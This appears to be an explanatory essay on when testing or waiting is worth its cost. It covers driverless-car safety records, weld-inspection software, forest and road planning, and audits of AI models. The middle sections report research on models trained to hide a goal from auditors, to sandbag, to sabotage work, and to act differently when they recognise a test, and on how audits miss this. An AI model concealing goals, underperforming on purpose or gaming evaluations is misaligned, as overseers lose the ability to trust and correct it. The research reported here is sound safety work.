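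But learning through use may explain less of the result than it seems to. In the two scenarios above, the cars that stay off the market become nearly perfect only five years later than those released earlier. Most of the difference of 520,000 lives probably comes from the 20 extra years on sale.

A more serious difficulty is that the cars in these scenarios really are at least 10% safer when they go on sale. Proving a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. A regulator who wanted to release the cars once they were 10% safer would have to rely on an estimate that depended heavily on a prior.

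Releasing the cars could itself serve as the test. Suppose driverless cars took over 1% of the roughly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year. With human drivers, about 327 people would die over that distance, compared with about 392 if the cars were 20% more dangerous. The difference is more than three times the usual random variation, so the regulator would probably notice it within a year, but by then the cars would have caused about 65 additional deaths.

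That plan works only if the regulator can take the cars off the road again. If it can, it would stop a bad car early, so release is more attractive than the average over a car's whole future suggests, especially if it starts with a small fleet. But a mistake might also be hard to recover from. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and she thought the right standard probably lay between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. (Her spouse was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles; RAND states that he had no influence on the work.)

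### Waymo's record

Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares them with human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, using police records and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury figures for unreported crashes.

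| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These rates imply about 182 injury crashes, of which about three were serious. The 95% confidence intervals for Waymo's rates, calculated with the exact Poisson method it uses, are about 0.58 to 0.78 for any injury and 0.002 to 0.032 for serious injury or death. Both intervals are far below the human rates. They account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for errors in the comparison, which Waymo accepts is imperfect. Waymo also lists a case as unknown if it can't get the police report in time, and one or two more serious crashes would noticeably change a count of three.

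The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, made its own comparison, which covered about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human ones, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. The institute's researchers had to estimate which of the many minor incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars a human driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 crashes, the interval around Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent than those of human drivers. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was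 small.

Earlier studies found similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues. The first, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. The second, over 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims suggest that little of the gap is due to human drivers having older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

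None of these studies settles whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to separate them. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Without any deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would almost have met RAND's minimum of 275 million.

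But there has been at least one death. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The Waymo may not have been to blame, but the death counts because the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the minimum distance rises to about 435 million miles. The record so far shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, and that limit is higher than the human rate of 1.09.

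The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes driving on fast rural roads and freeways. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts that rate at between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. In addition, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so a crash on those miles could kill only people outside the Waymo.

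The large fall in serious injuries is still good evidence that deaths have fallen too. It would be misleading only if Waymo's cars had a rare kind of failure that was much more likely to kill than an ordinary crash. For example, a cyberattack or a faulty software update could affect thousands of cars at once. The miles would then not be independent trials, so a long clean record would give less assurance than the 3/n bound suggests.

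Waymo's 271 million miles were a test on city streets, and safety there also does not establish safety elsewhere. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that California suspended Waymo's driverless service on freeways in November 2026, after one car drove into a construction zone and another tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

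### A budget for checking welds

Deciding how much more testing is worthwhile is easier when all the costs are in money. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) works through this decision for software that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. The title refers to the British rule that operators should make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which any further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it is worth.

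An operator can pay an inspector £350 to examine each image, rely on the software, or send the inspector only images the software labels as one of the two worst defects. Di Francesco and colleagues assume the inspector never makes a mistake. The software correctly identified one of those defects, lack of penetration (where the weld metal doesn't go deep enough), in all 60 test images that showed it. Even so, relying on the software costs an average of £4,502 for each such weld, including repairs, compared with £3,350 for using the inspector.

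The choice between the software and the inspector depends on the prior. Di Francesco and colleagues start by treating every combination of probabilities for the software's four possible labels as equally likely. After 60 correct answers, this leaves a 1/64 chance that the software will call the next such weld sound. A missed defect of this kind costs £97,500 on average, so the chance of a miss adds about £1,500 to the cost of each weld. An operator who took the 60 correct answers to mean that the software never errs would put its cost at £3,000 and choose it over the inspector. Under their prior, the software would need about 270 correct answers in a row to become cheaper than the inspector.

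More testing might show that the software is reliable enough to replace the inspector for these welds. Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that perfect knowledge of its reliability would be worth up to £5,107 for a project with 100 such images. If more testing would cost more than that, the operator should pay the inspector instead.

Further testing is worth nothing for sound welds, even though the software mislabelled 5 of the 77 test images. Sending only suspected defects to the inspector is already by far the cheapest option, and knowing the error rate better wouldn't change that. Testing is worth most for lack of penetration, even though the software had made no mistakes on that defect, because the costs of the options are close enough for new evidence to change the decision.

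The operator doesn't know in advance which welds are defective, and so has to weight each type by how common it is when setting a real budget. If the three types of defect are equally common and more than about 84.5% of welds are sound, the cheapest policy overall is to send only suspected defects to the inspector. As with the clinical trials, the budget also grows with the number of cases, to about £510,000 for 10,000 images of welds that lack penetration.

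## Auditing a model with a planted goal

A long enough record of driving or weld inspection shows roughly how often a system will fail. Counting failures works less well if a model has a goal its developers don't know about, because the model might behave well throughout the tests and badly afterwards. The developers then need evidence about the goal itself. Researchers have measured how good such evidence is by planting a goal in a model and asking people who don't know the goal to find it.

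Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran one such experiment in 2025. The planted goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as preferring recipes with chocolate whether or not it suits the dish. They trained a version of Claude to put high scores ahead of what people wanted, and to hide this when anyone asked.

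*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a later copy of the model, trained in three stages. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about the biases, then used examples and rewards to make it act on them, and finally trained it to resist attempts to extract a confession. One of the biases was a strong dislike of answers that admit to flaws in the training process, so keeping the secret was part of the goal. The copy exploited five biases that the later training had left out, which suggests that it had learned the general goal and not just a list of habits.

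Four teams audited the original model. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the goal despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, spoke of teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

One method was to make the model write the user's next message. It had learned to hide its goal only when answering as the assistant, and the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the goal. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Some of these parts became active when the hidden goal was relevant, even in harmless conversations.

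### What the audit is worth

In the release example, a test with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f is worth 5d − 9f to the company if it withholds flagged models and releases the rest. Across all four teams, d is 0.75. The audit is then worth 3.75 if it never flags a safe model, 2.85 if it flags 10% of them, and nothing if it flags more than about 42%.

We can't tell from the experiment which of these is right, because it used only one model, and that model did have a hidden goal. A team that always reported a hidden goal would have been right that there was one. But the teams also had to name the goal, which gives some protection against false alarms. If a team claims that a model adds chocolate to recipes to score well with reward models, the developer can test the claim by asking the model for more recipes. The developer has much less to check if the team reports only that something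 seems wrong.

The detection rate is uncertain too. Even if each team with full access had only a 37% chance of success, all three would succeed about 5% of the time. The teams also examined the same model, so their results are weak evidence of how often they would find other goals. On the original model, two simple methods revealed something in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Both essentially failed when Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried them on their copy.

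Marks told VentureBeat that if expert auditors fail to find a hidden goal, "that will provide some assurance". Suppose a company starts with a 10% probability that its model is unsafe, and the auditors never raise false alarms. A clean audit lowers that probability to 2.7% if the auditors detect 75% of unsafe models, but only to 6.5% if they detect 37%.

### Adding harmless models

Two later experiments included harmless models, which made it possible to count false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and its partners of sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and another team had to identify which ones did so.

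After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. They were confident that only one of the five was fit to deploy, and that was the underperformer they had missed. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the model they had missed, but lowered their probability that the one they had caught earlier was underperforming from 93% to 49%, just below the 50% line. They still accused two of the three harmless models.

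Five models are too few to base a release policy on. Taken literally, the first result would have the company release models that the auditors flag and withhold any that they clear, since the only model they cleared was guilty. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from so few models and a single team of auditors. The people preparing the models were also trying to fool the auditors, and gave some of the harmless ones odd habits, such as switching languages, that made them look suspicious, so a developer's own model would probably be easier to judge.

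In the same experiment, training on a single correct answer from a test restored both underperforming models to full performance on that test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any possible underperformance. They can do this without knowing which models are underperforming, so a method for detecting underperformance becomes less valuable. The researchers warn, though, that planted underperformance may be easier to remove than the kind a model develops by itself.

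The other experiment had a much better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with each model. One researcher used these to correctly identify all five models within two hours.

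A perfect test would be worth the full 5 to the company, and this one made no mistakes, but it was tried on only two harmless models. A test that flagged 77% of harmless models would still clear both about 5% of the time. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to evade an audit. The result suggests that Anthropic would notice a model that sabotaged its work openly, but we can learn little from it about a model that hid its intentions.

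### Automated auditors

It is hard to collect enough results from human teams, because they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. An automated auditor can start again as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent found the goal from the original experiment in 13% of its runs. When Anthropic combined the findings of many runs, the rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had used the same task to develop it.

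*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing agent on 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write varied prompts. The tool worked much better on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with a success rate of 86.6% on one group. It helped little or not at all on models that had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing.

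Some tools lowered the agent's success rate. One that altered the model's internal activity to make the model more honest lowered it to 22.3%. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the decision-maker uses new evidence correctly, and the agent often failed to separate useful evidence from noise. The theorem also assumes that evidence is free, but the agent had a limited budget, so time spent on a poor tool left less for the rest of the audit.

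An agent succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was right. The success rates don't measure the work of checking the guesses. In a real audit, the developer would receive ten guesses even about a harmless model, and someone would have to check them all.

The table's last column applies the company's formula to the observed rates. Where there were no harmless models, the calculation uses a false-alarm rate of zero, so the figure is an upper limit.

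| Audit | Planted flaw found | Harmless models flagged | Gain from following the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four human teams, hidden goal | 3 of 4 teams | None included | At most 3.75 |
| Automated agent, same goal, single run | 13% of runs | None included | At most 0.65 |
| Automated agent, same goal, combined runs | 42% | None included | At most 2.1 |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | 58% of runs | None included | At most 2.9 |
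| Underperformance, 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | −6.5 |
| Underperformance, 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | −3.5 |
| Open sabotage, two hours | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 5 |

The range from −6.5 to 5 is too wide to give a general value for an audit. A developer would need audit results on models with the kinds of flaws it fears and on harmless models like its own.

### Models that recognise a test

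Even an audit with good measured rates may fail if a model can tell that it is in a test. Suppose that every unsafe model recognises the test and behaves exactly as a safe one would. If safe models get a clear result with probability q, then so do unsafe ones, and

P(unsafe | clear) = 0.1 × q / (0.1 × q + 0.9 × q) = 0.1.

The posterior equals the prior whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing and the company shouldn't pay for it at any price.

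If only some unsafe models behave like safe ones during a test, the test loses part of its value. The earlier test has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. If w is the share of unsafe models that behave this way, the detection rate falls to 0.8 − 0.7w and the test's value falls from 3.1 to 3.1 − 3.5w, reaching zero when w is about 89%.

The loss matters more when the potential harm is large. At a cost of 1, the original test was worth buying for harms of up to 355. If w is 20%, that limit falls to about 209. For harms above the limit, the company is better off withholding the model without buying the test.

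A company that doesn't know about the problem can do worse than if it had never tested. Suppose the harm is 300. Without a test, the company withholds the model and gets 0. If it trusts the advertised detection rate of 0.8, it releases models with a clear result and expects to gain 2.1. But if all unsafe models behave like safe ones in the test, the true expected value of this policy is 8.1 − 0.09 × 300 = −18.9.

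*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in an evaluation. If the results would have provided no information, the developer lost nothing by the refusal and was less likely to mistake a clean result for evidence of safety.

Estimates of how often models recognise tests vary widely. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives a rate of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Because these are different models, the gap doesn't measure the effect of the training. But *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's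 o3 and later models, reasoning about grading and oversight became more common during some training meant only to improve their abilities.

The choice of test also affects these rates. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites an Apollo study in which Sonnet 3.7 reasoned about evaluation in up to a third of runs, far above 1–2%. It also cites an Anthropic report that the rate for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum review, puts the rate for Sonnet 4.5 at 10–15% in behavioural audits.

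All these figures count only the times a model mentions a test, but it may recognise one without saying so. Li and colleagues instead asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 conversations came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

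A model's recognition of a test weakens the evidence only if it changes what the model does, and findings conflict on whether it does. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed models' awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added to it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% across conditions.

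*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that, without countermeasures, a model's awareness of being tested undermines the conclusions people draw from the test. This seems too strong for the models that behave the same whether or not they are aware of a test. But the average model's behavior should give a developer little reassurance, because w is the share among unsafe models, and a model with something to hide has more reason than others to behave well in a test. None of these studies measures that share.

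One countermeasure is to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code that a model would have in real use. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating on coding tasks hardly changed, which is mild evidence that they hadn't been hiding cheating in the less realistic audits. Awareness of being tested can also cause false alarms. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it recognises a simulation in which nothing has consequences.

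### Whether checking can keep up

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that it will get harder to check what AI systems do. More computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. Automation also removes the junior jobs in which people learn to check. As the gap between the two costs widens, companies find it profitable to use systems that nobody has verified, and other people bear much of the risk.

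The release example shows that companies may test too little even if tests don't become more expensive. Suppose an unsafe model does 50 of harm, but the company bears only 10 of it. Testing would save the company 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 in expected harm but lose it 0.9 through false alarms, so it releases the model without testing. If the company bore all the harm, the test would be worth a net 3.1. This supports Catalini and colleagues' recommendation to make companies liable for such risks.

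Cheaper automation can also lower the value of a test, because each false alarm then makes the company forgo a more valuable release. If a safe release is worth 40 to the company instead of 10, and the company bears all the harm, the same test is worth only 0.4. A test that never flagged safe models would keep its value.

The assumption that checking depends on human time looks only partly right. In the sabotage experiment, one researcher could judge five models in two hours only because an agent produced and scored thousands of transcripts. But the agent's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

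Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can take over this work, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of unsafe models. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of unsafe models get past both. But if 10% of unsafe models are undetectable by any AI checker, and the checkers' other mistakes are independent, about 11% get past both, and adding more AI checkers can't bring that below 10%.

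Shared blind spots don't seem to explain the agent's failure in the sabotage experiment. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage when it scored and summarized individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it averaged over thousands of them. Better software might fix that. Researchers will find it harder to learn how common shared blind spots are, because they can only plant flaws they have thought of.

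The argument also applies better to auditing a model than to having people check every piece of work it produces. The cost of checking every piece grows with the amount of work. An audit covers all the model's later uses, so it becomes more worthwhile as use grows, like a trial of a treatment that more patients will need. Developers still have to repeat the audit for each new model, and it can't guarantee that any particular piece of work is correct.

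Catalini and colleagues describe several ways to narrow the gap, including tools that condense an AI system's behaviour into something experts can review, and AI-assisted practice to train new experts. They also suggest designing systems to fall back on safe behaviour when oversight fails, which would reduce the need for tests instead of making them cheaper. If this fallback cut the harm from an unsafe model from 50 to 20, the company's test would be worth 0.7, less than its price of 1, so the company should release the model without testing it.

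## A road through a Paris forest: choices that cannot be undone

Tests and audits cost money, but some evidence arrives on its own if people wait. It is useful only if they still have a choice when it arrives. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studies this problem using the question of whether to destroy public forest for a ring road around Paris. Planners who keep the forest can still build the road later, but they can't get the old forest back once they build it.

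Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible choices more often than they should, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

### What keeping the forest is worth

Suppose the road would be worth 3 to the public in each of two periods. The forest is worth 2 in the first period. In the second it will be worth either 0, with a probability of 0.6, or 7, with a probability of 0.4, perhaps depending on how many people move nearby. Its average worth in the second period is 2.8. (These figures are invented.)

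| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Build later | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Never build | 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

On these averages, the planners should build now. But suppose they will learn what the forest is worth before the second period. Planners who wait can then build the road if the forest is worth 0 and keep the forest if it is worth 7. Waiting is then worth 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.6, so they should wait.

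Without the information, the best plan that keeps the forest for now is worth 5. With it, keeping the forest is worth 6.6. The difference of 1.6 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The latter is only 0.6 here, because planners who expected to learn nothing would build now and get 6.

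The 6.6 is an expected value, so planners who wait are still maximising expected value. Planners would go wrong if they replaced the forest's worth with 2.8 before considering what they could do once they knew the true figure. The table of three plans leaves out the plan to wait and then decide.

Waiting loses the planners 1, because the forest is worth 1 less than the road in the first period, so they should treat waiting like buying a test for 1. If they have only a probability q of learning the forest's worth in time, waiting is worth 5 + 1.6q, compared with 6 for building now, and they should wait only if q is above 62.5%. An imperfect study may not justify waiting either. If it identified a valuable forest 80% of the time and mistook a worthless one for valuable 10% of the time, waiting would be worth 6.1, and the planners should wait. If it identified only 70% of valuable forests, waiting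 would be worth 5.94, and they should build now.

In a single choice with nothing more to learn, only the average matters. Here the spread matters too:

| Forest's worth in the second period | Average | Build now | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3.6, equally likely | 2.8 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0 (probability 0.6) or 7 (0.4) | 2.8 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 0 (probability 0.8) or 14 (0.2) | 2.8 | 6 | 7.2 |

A wider spread in the forest's possible value makes waiting more valuable, because the planners can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth a lot and build the road if it doesn't.

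### Why the effect holds for a yes-or-no choice

In the same year, Arrow and Fisher (1974) similarly concluded in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental costs calls for more caution towards activities that do irreversible damage. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a short proof for an all-or-nothing choice. If the planners build now, they have nothing left to decide, so building is worth 6 however much they learn afterwards. If they wait, they still have a choice, and by Good's theorem better information can only raise the expected value of waiting. The prospect of better information can therefore change the best decision from building to waiting, but never the reverse.

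The reasoning also applies to choosing between projects. *Information Gains of the Policy Maker* (Denant-Boèmont and Hammiche, 2000) uses quasi-option value to compare an irreversible motorway with a flexible rail project that lets the government put off its decision about the motorway.

### Epstein's condition

Planners may also be able to clear only part of a forest. In Epstein's example, a planner can turn any share of a piece of farmland into highway now and more later, but can't turn highway back into farmland. The more the planner expects to learn before the second decision, the less land they should pave now.

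This follows from a general condition. Let a be the first choice, such as the share of the land left unpaved, and b the second. If the planner holds probabilities p when choosing b, the best they can expect is

j(a, p) = max Σ p(x) × U(x, a, b),

where the maximum is over b and the sum is over the states x. Now take the slope of j with respect to a, which is the gain from leaving slightly more land unpaved. Epstein proved that better information raises the best a if this slope is a convex function of p, and lowers it if the slope is concave. A convex function curves or bends upwards, like Ramsey's graph of the value of the best choice, so better information raises its average in the same way. If the function is neither convex nor concave, some kinds of information raise the best a and others lower it.

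Let q be the probability that the forest is worth 7. For each unit of forest left standing, the planners can later choose between keeping it, which is worth 7q, and building on it, which is worth 3. Leaving it standing therefore gains them max(0, 7q − 3) in the second period. This gain is zero until q reaches 3/7, about 43%, and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex. At the prior of 0.4, the gain is zero. Once the planners know the truth, q is either 0 or 1, and the average gain is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, the quasi-option value.

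### When learning favours acting sooner

Henry's result assumes that nobody can undo the road. If the planners could restore the forest for the second period at a cost of c, they could build now and restore the forest if it proved valuable. With c below 4, the expected value of this plan would be 3 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (7 − c) = 7.6 − 0.4c. Waiting is worth 6.6, so they should build at once if c is below 2.5, even though they expect to learn more.

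Acting can even be the choice that keeps options open, in which case the prospect of information can favor acting sooner. Suppose the planners must build the road now or never, perhaps because houses will soon block the rest of its route, but can later restore the forest at a cost of 2. The probability that the forest is valuable is 0.6. If they expect to learn nothing, never building is worth 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2 and building is worth 6, so they keep the forest. If they expect to learn later whether the forest is valuable, building now is worth 3 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2, so they build.

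A first choice can also change the value of later choices without ruling any of them out. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, discuss a climate model by Ulph and Ulph in which expecting to learn about the damage from emissions can justify higher emissions now. For example, suppose emissions of e are worth e − e²/2 in each of two periods, and total emissions of S do damage of x × S²/2, where x is equally likely to be 0 or 2. A planner who expects to learn nothing should emit 1/3 in each period. A planner who will learn x before the second period should emit 1/2 in the first, then 1 if emissions prove harmless and 0 if they prove harmful. Emitting more at first is better in this case because the planner can cut emissions later if necessary. Salanié and Treich confirm Ulph and Ulph's result for quadratic functions like these, but show that other functions can reverse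 it.

Epstein found a similar ambiguity in saving. Suppose a person has $100 to spend over three periods. Money saved in the first period earns nothing, and money saved in the second is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter. If they will learn the return before the second period, they have a reason to save more in the first, because they can't get back what they spend. But the information also makes them better off later, which is a reason to spend more now.

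Which reason is stronger depends on their relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they spend more. If their risk aversion is 0.5, the prospect of information raises their first-period saving from $71.93 to $73.77. If it is 2, the prospect lowers their saving from $71.08 to $70.34. If it is 1, the prospect has no effect on their saving.

Salanié and Treich conclude that "ambiguity is the rule". They show that even in the forest problem, the direction of the effect becomes uncertain if a choice can be undone at a smoothly rising cost instead of being permanent. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to Henry and argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but agrees that it fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another, as in the saving example with a risk aversion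 of 2.

The proof still holds for a yes-or-no choice that nobody can undo, as long as the information will arrive whatever is chosen. But Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* (1997) shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when people can learn only by taking the irreversible step, and applies this to the release of genetically modified organisms.

### Students who expect to learn more

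Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested whether people respond to the prospect of information as Henry's result implies they should. Students first chose a portfolio, which determined how free they would be in a later investment decision. They chose more flexible portfolios when they expected more information before the second decision, as the theory predicts.

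A companion paper in French, *Expérimentations sur les choix séquentiels* (Willinger and Rauchs, 1996), reports that the effect is also compatible with behaviour that does not maximise expected utility. The experiment therefore supports Henry's prediction about what people do, but not the assumption that they decide by calculating expected utilities.

People also find it easier to respond in the right direction than by the right amount. In another laboratory task, students chose when to make an irreversible investment, and most invested too early.

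### Deploying, piloting or waiting

Companies face the same problem when they invest. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that most investment spending is largely irreversible, but that firms can delay it until they know more about prices, costs and markets. Economists call the opportunity to make such an investment a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later.

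Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies this idea to firms that are deciding whether to use AI. In his model, a firm's earnings from AI equal its own capability multiplied by the quality of the best available AI. In his numerical example, the firm starts with a capability of 0.8 and AI has a quality of 1, which will improve by an uncertain amount before the second period. The firm has three options:

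- It can deploy AI now, at a cost of 2 that it can't recover. It earns 0.8 at once, and experience raises its capability to 1. But its installed system captures only part of the later improvement in AI.
- It can wait, see how good AI becomes, and then deploy only if that is profitable.
- It can run a pilot, at a cost of 0.12. The pilot earns nothing directly but raises the firm's capability to 1.2, and the firm can still decide about deployment later.

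Suppose the firm expects AI to reach a quality of 1.8, its installed system would capture 20% of the improvement, and earnings in the second period count for 5% less than earnings now. Deploying is then worth

0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = −0.098.

A firm that waits will deploy only if quality rises above 2.5, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. After a pilot, it will deploy if quality rises above about 1.67. These are Tewari's results for several cases:

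| Expected quality of AI | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

As with the forest, more uncertainty about the future raises the value of waiting but not of committing now. It also raises the value of a pilot, because the firm can abandon its plans if AI improves too little.

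Faster expected progress can be a reason to postpone deployment. If the installed system captures 20% of the improvement, raising the expected quality from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.114 to the value of deploying but 0.609 to the value of a pilot. But the share that the system must capture to make deploying the best option falls from about 66% at an expected quality of 1.4 to about 48% at 1.8, then rises to about 73% at 2.4.

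A pilot is better than waiting only if it adds more to the value of the later decision than it costs. At an expected quality of 1.8 it adds about 0.22, so it is worth its cost of 0.12. At 1.4 it adds less than 0.02, so the firm should not run it. Tewari points out that what a firm learns from a polished demonstration may be useless once the underlying AI model changes.

Tewari chose the figures for illustration and didn't estimate them from real firms. He works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI companies, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by these themes. His pilot also differs from a safety test because it raises the firm's capability by a known amount, and the firm learns how good AI has become whether or not it runs the pilot. Tewari notes that a real pilot might also reveal whether the planned use is viable, which would make it more valuable.

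The model probably understates the value of deploying, because in it a firm can't replace a system it has deployed. A firm whose system captures 20% of the improvement would gain by paying the cost of 2 again if AI reached a quality above 3.5. The main results also leave out competitors. If rivals would take customers from a firm that didn't deploy at once, the firm should subtract that loss from the values of piloting and waiting. At an expected quality of 2.4 and a captured share of 20%, deploying would become the best choice only if the loss exceeded 0.71.

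## Beta testing and Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos

In Tewari's model, a firm that waits still sees how good AI has become. But a developer that waits can't learn the facts about its system that emerge only when people use it, such as how criminals misuse it or how much users come to depend on it. It can instead run a beta test, which means releasing the system to a limited group and using the results to decide whether to release it to everyone else.

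A beta test can itself do harm. Testing with a larger group is likely to teach the developer more, but it also does more damage if the system is unsafe. Three economists have worked out how large the group should be, and in 2026 they cited Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos as a real case.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model showed that AI could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine.

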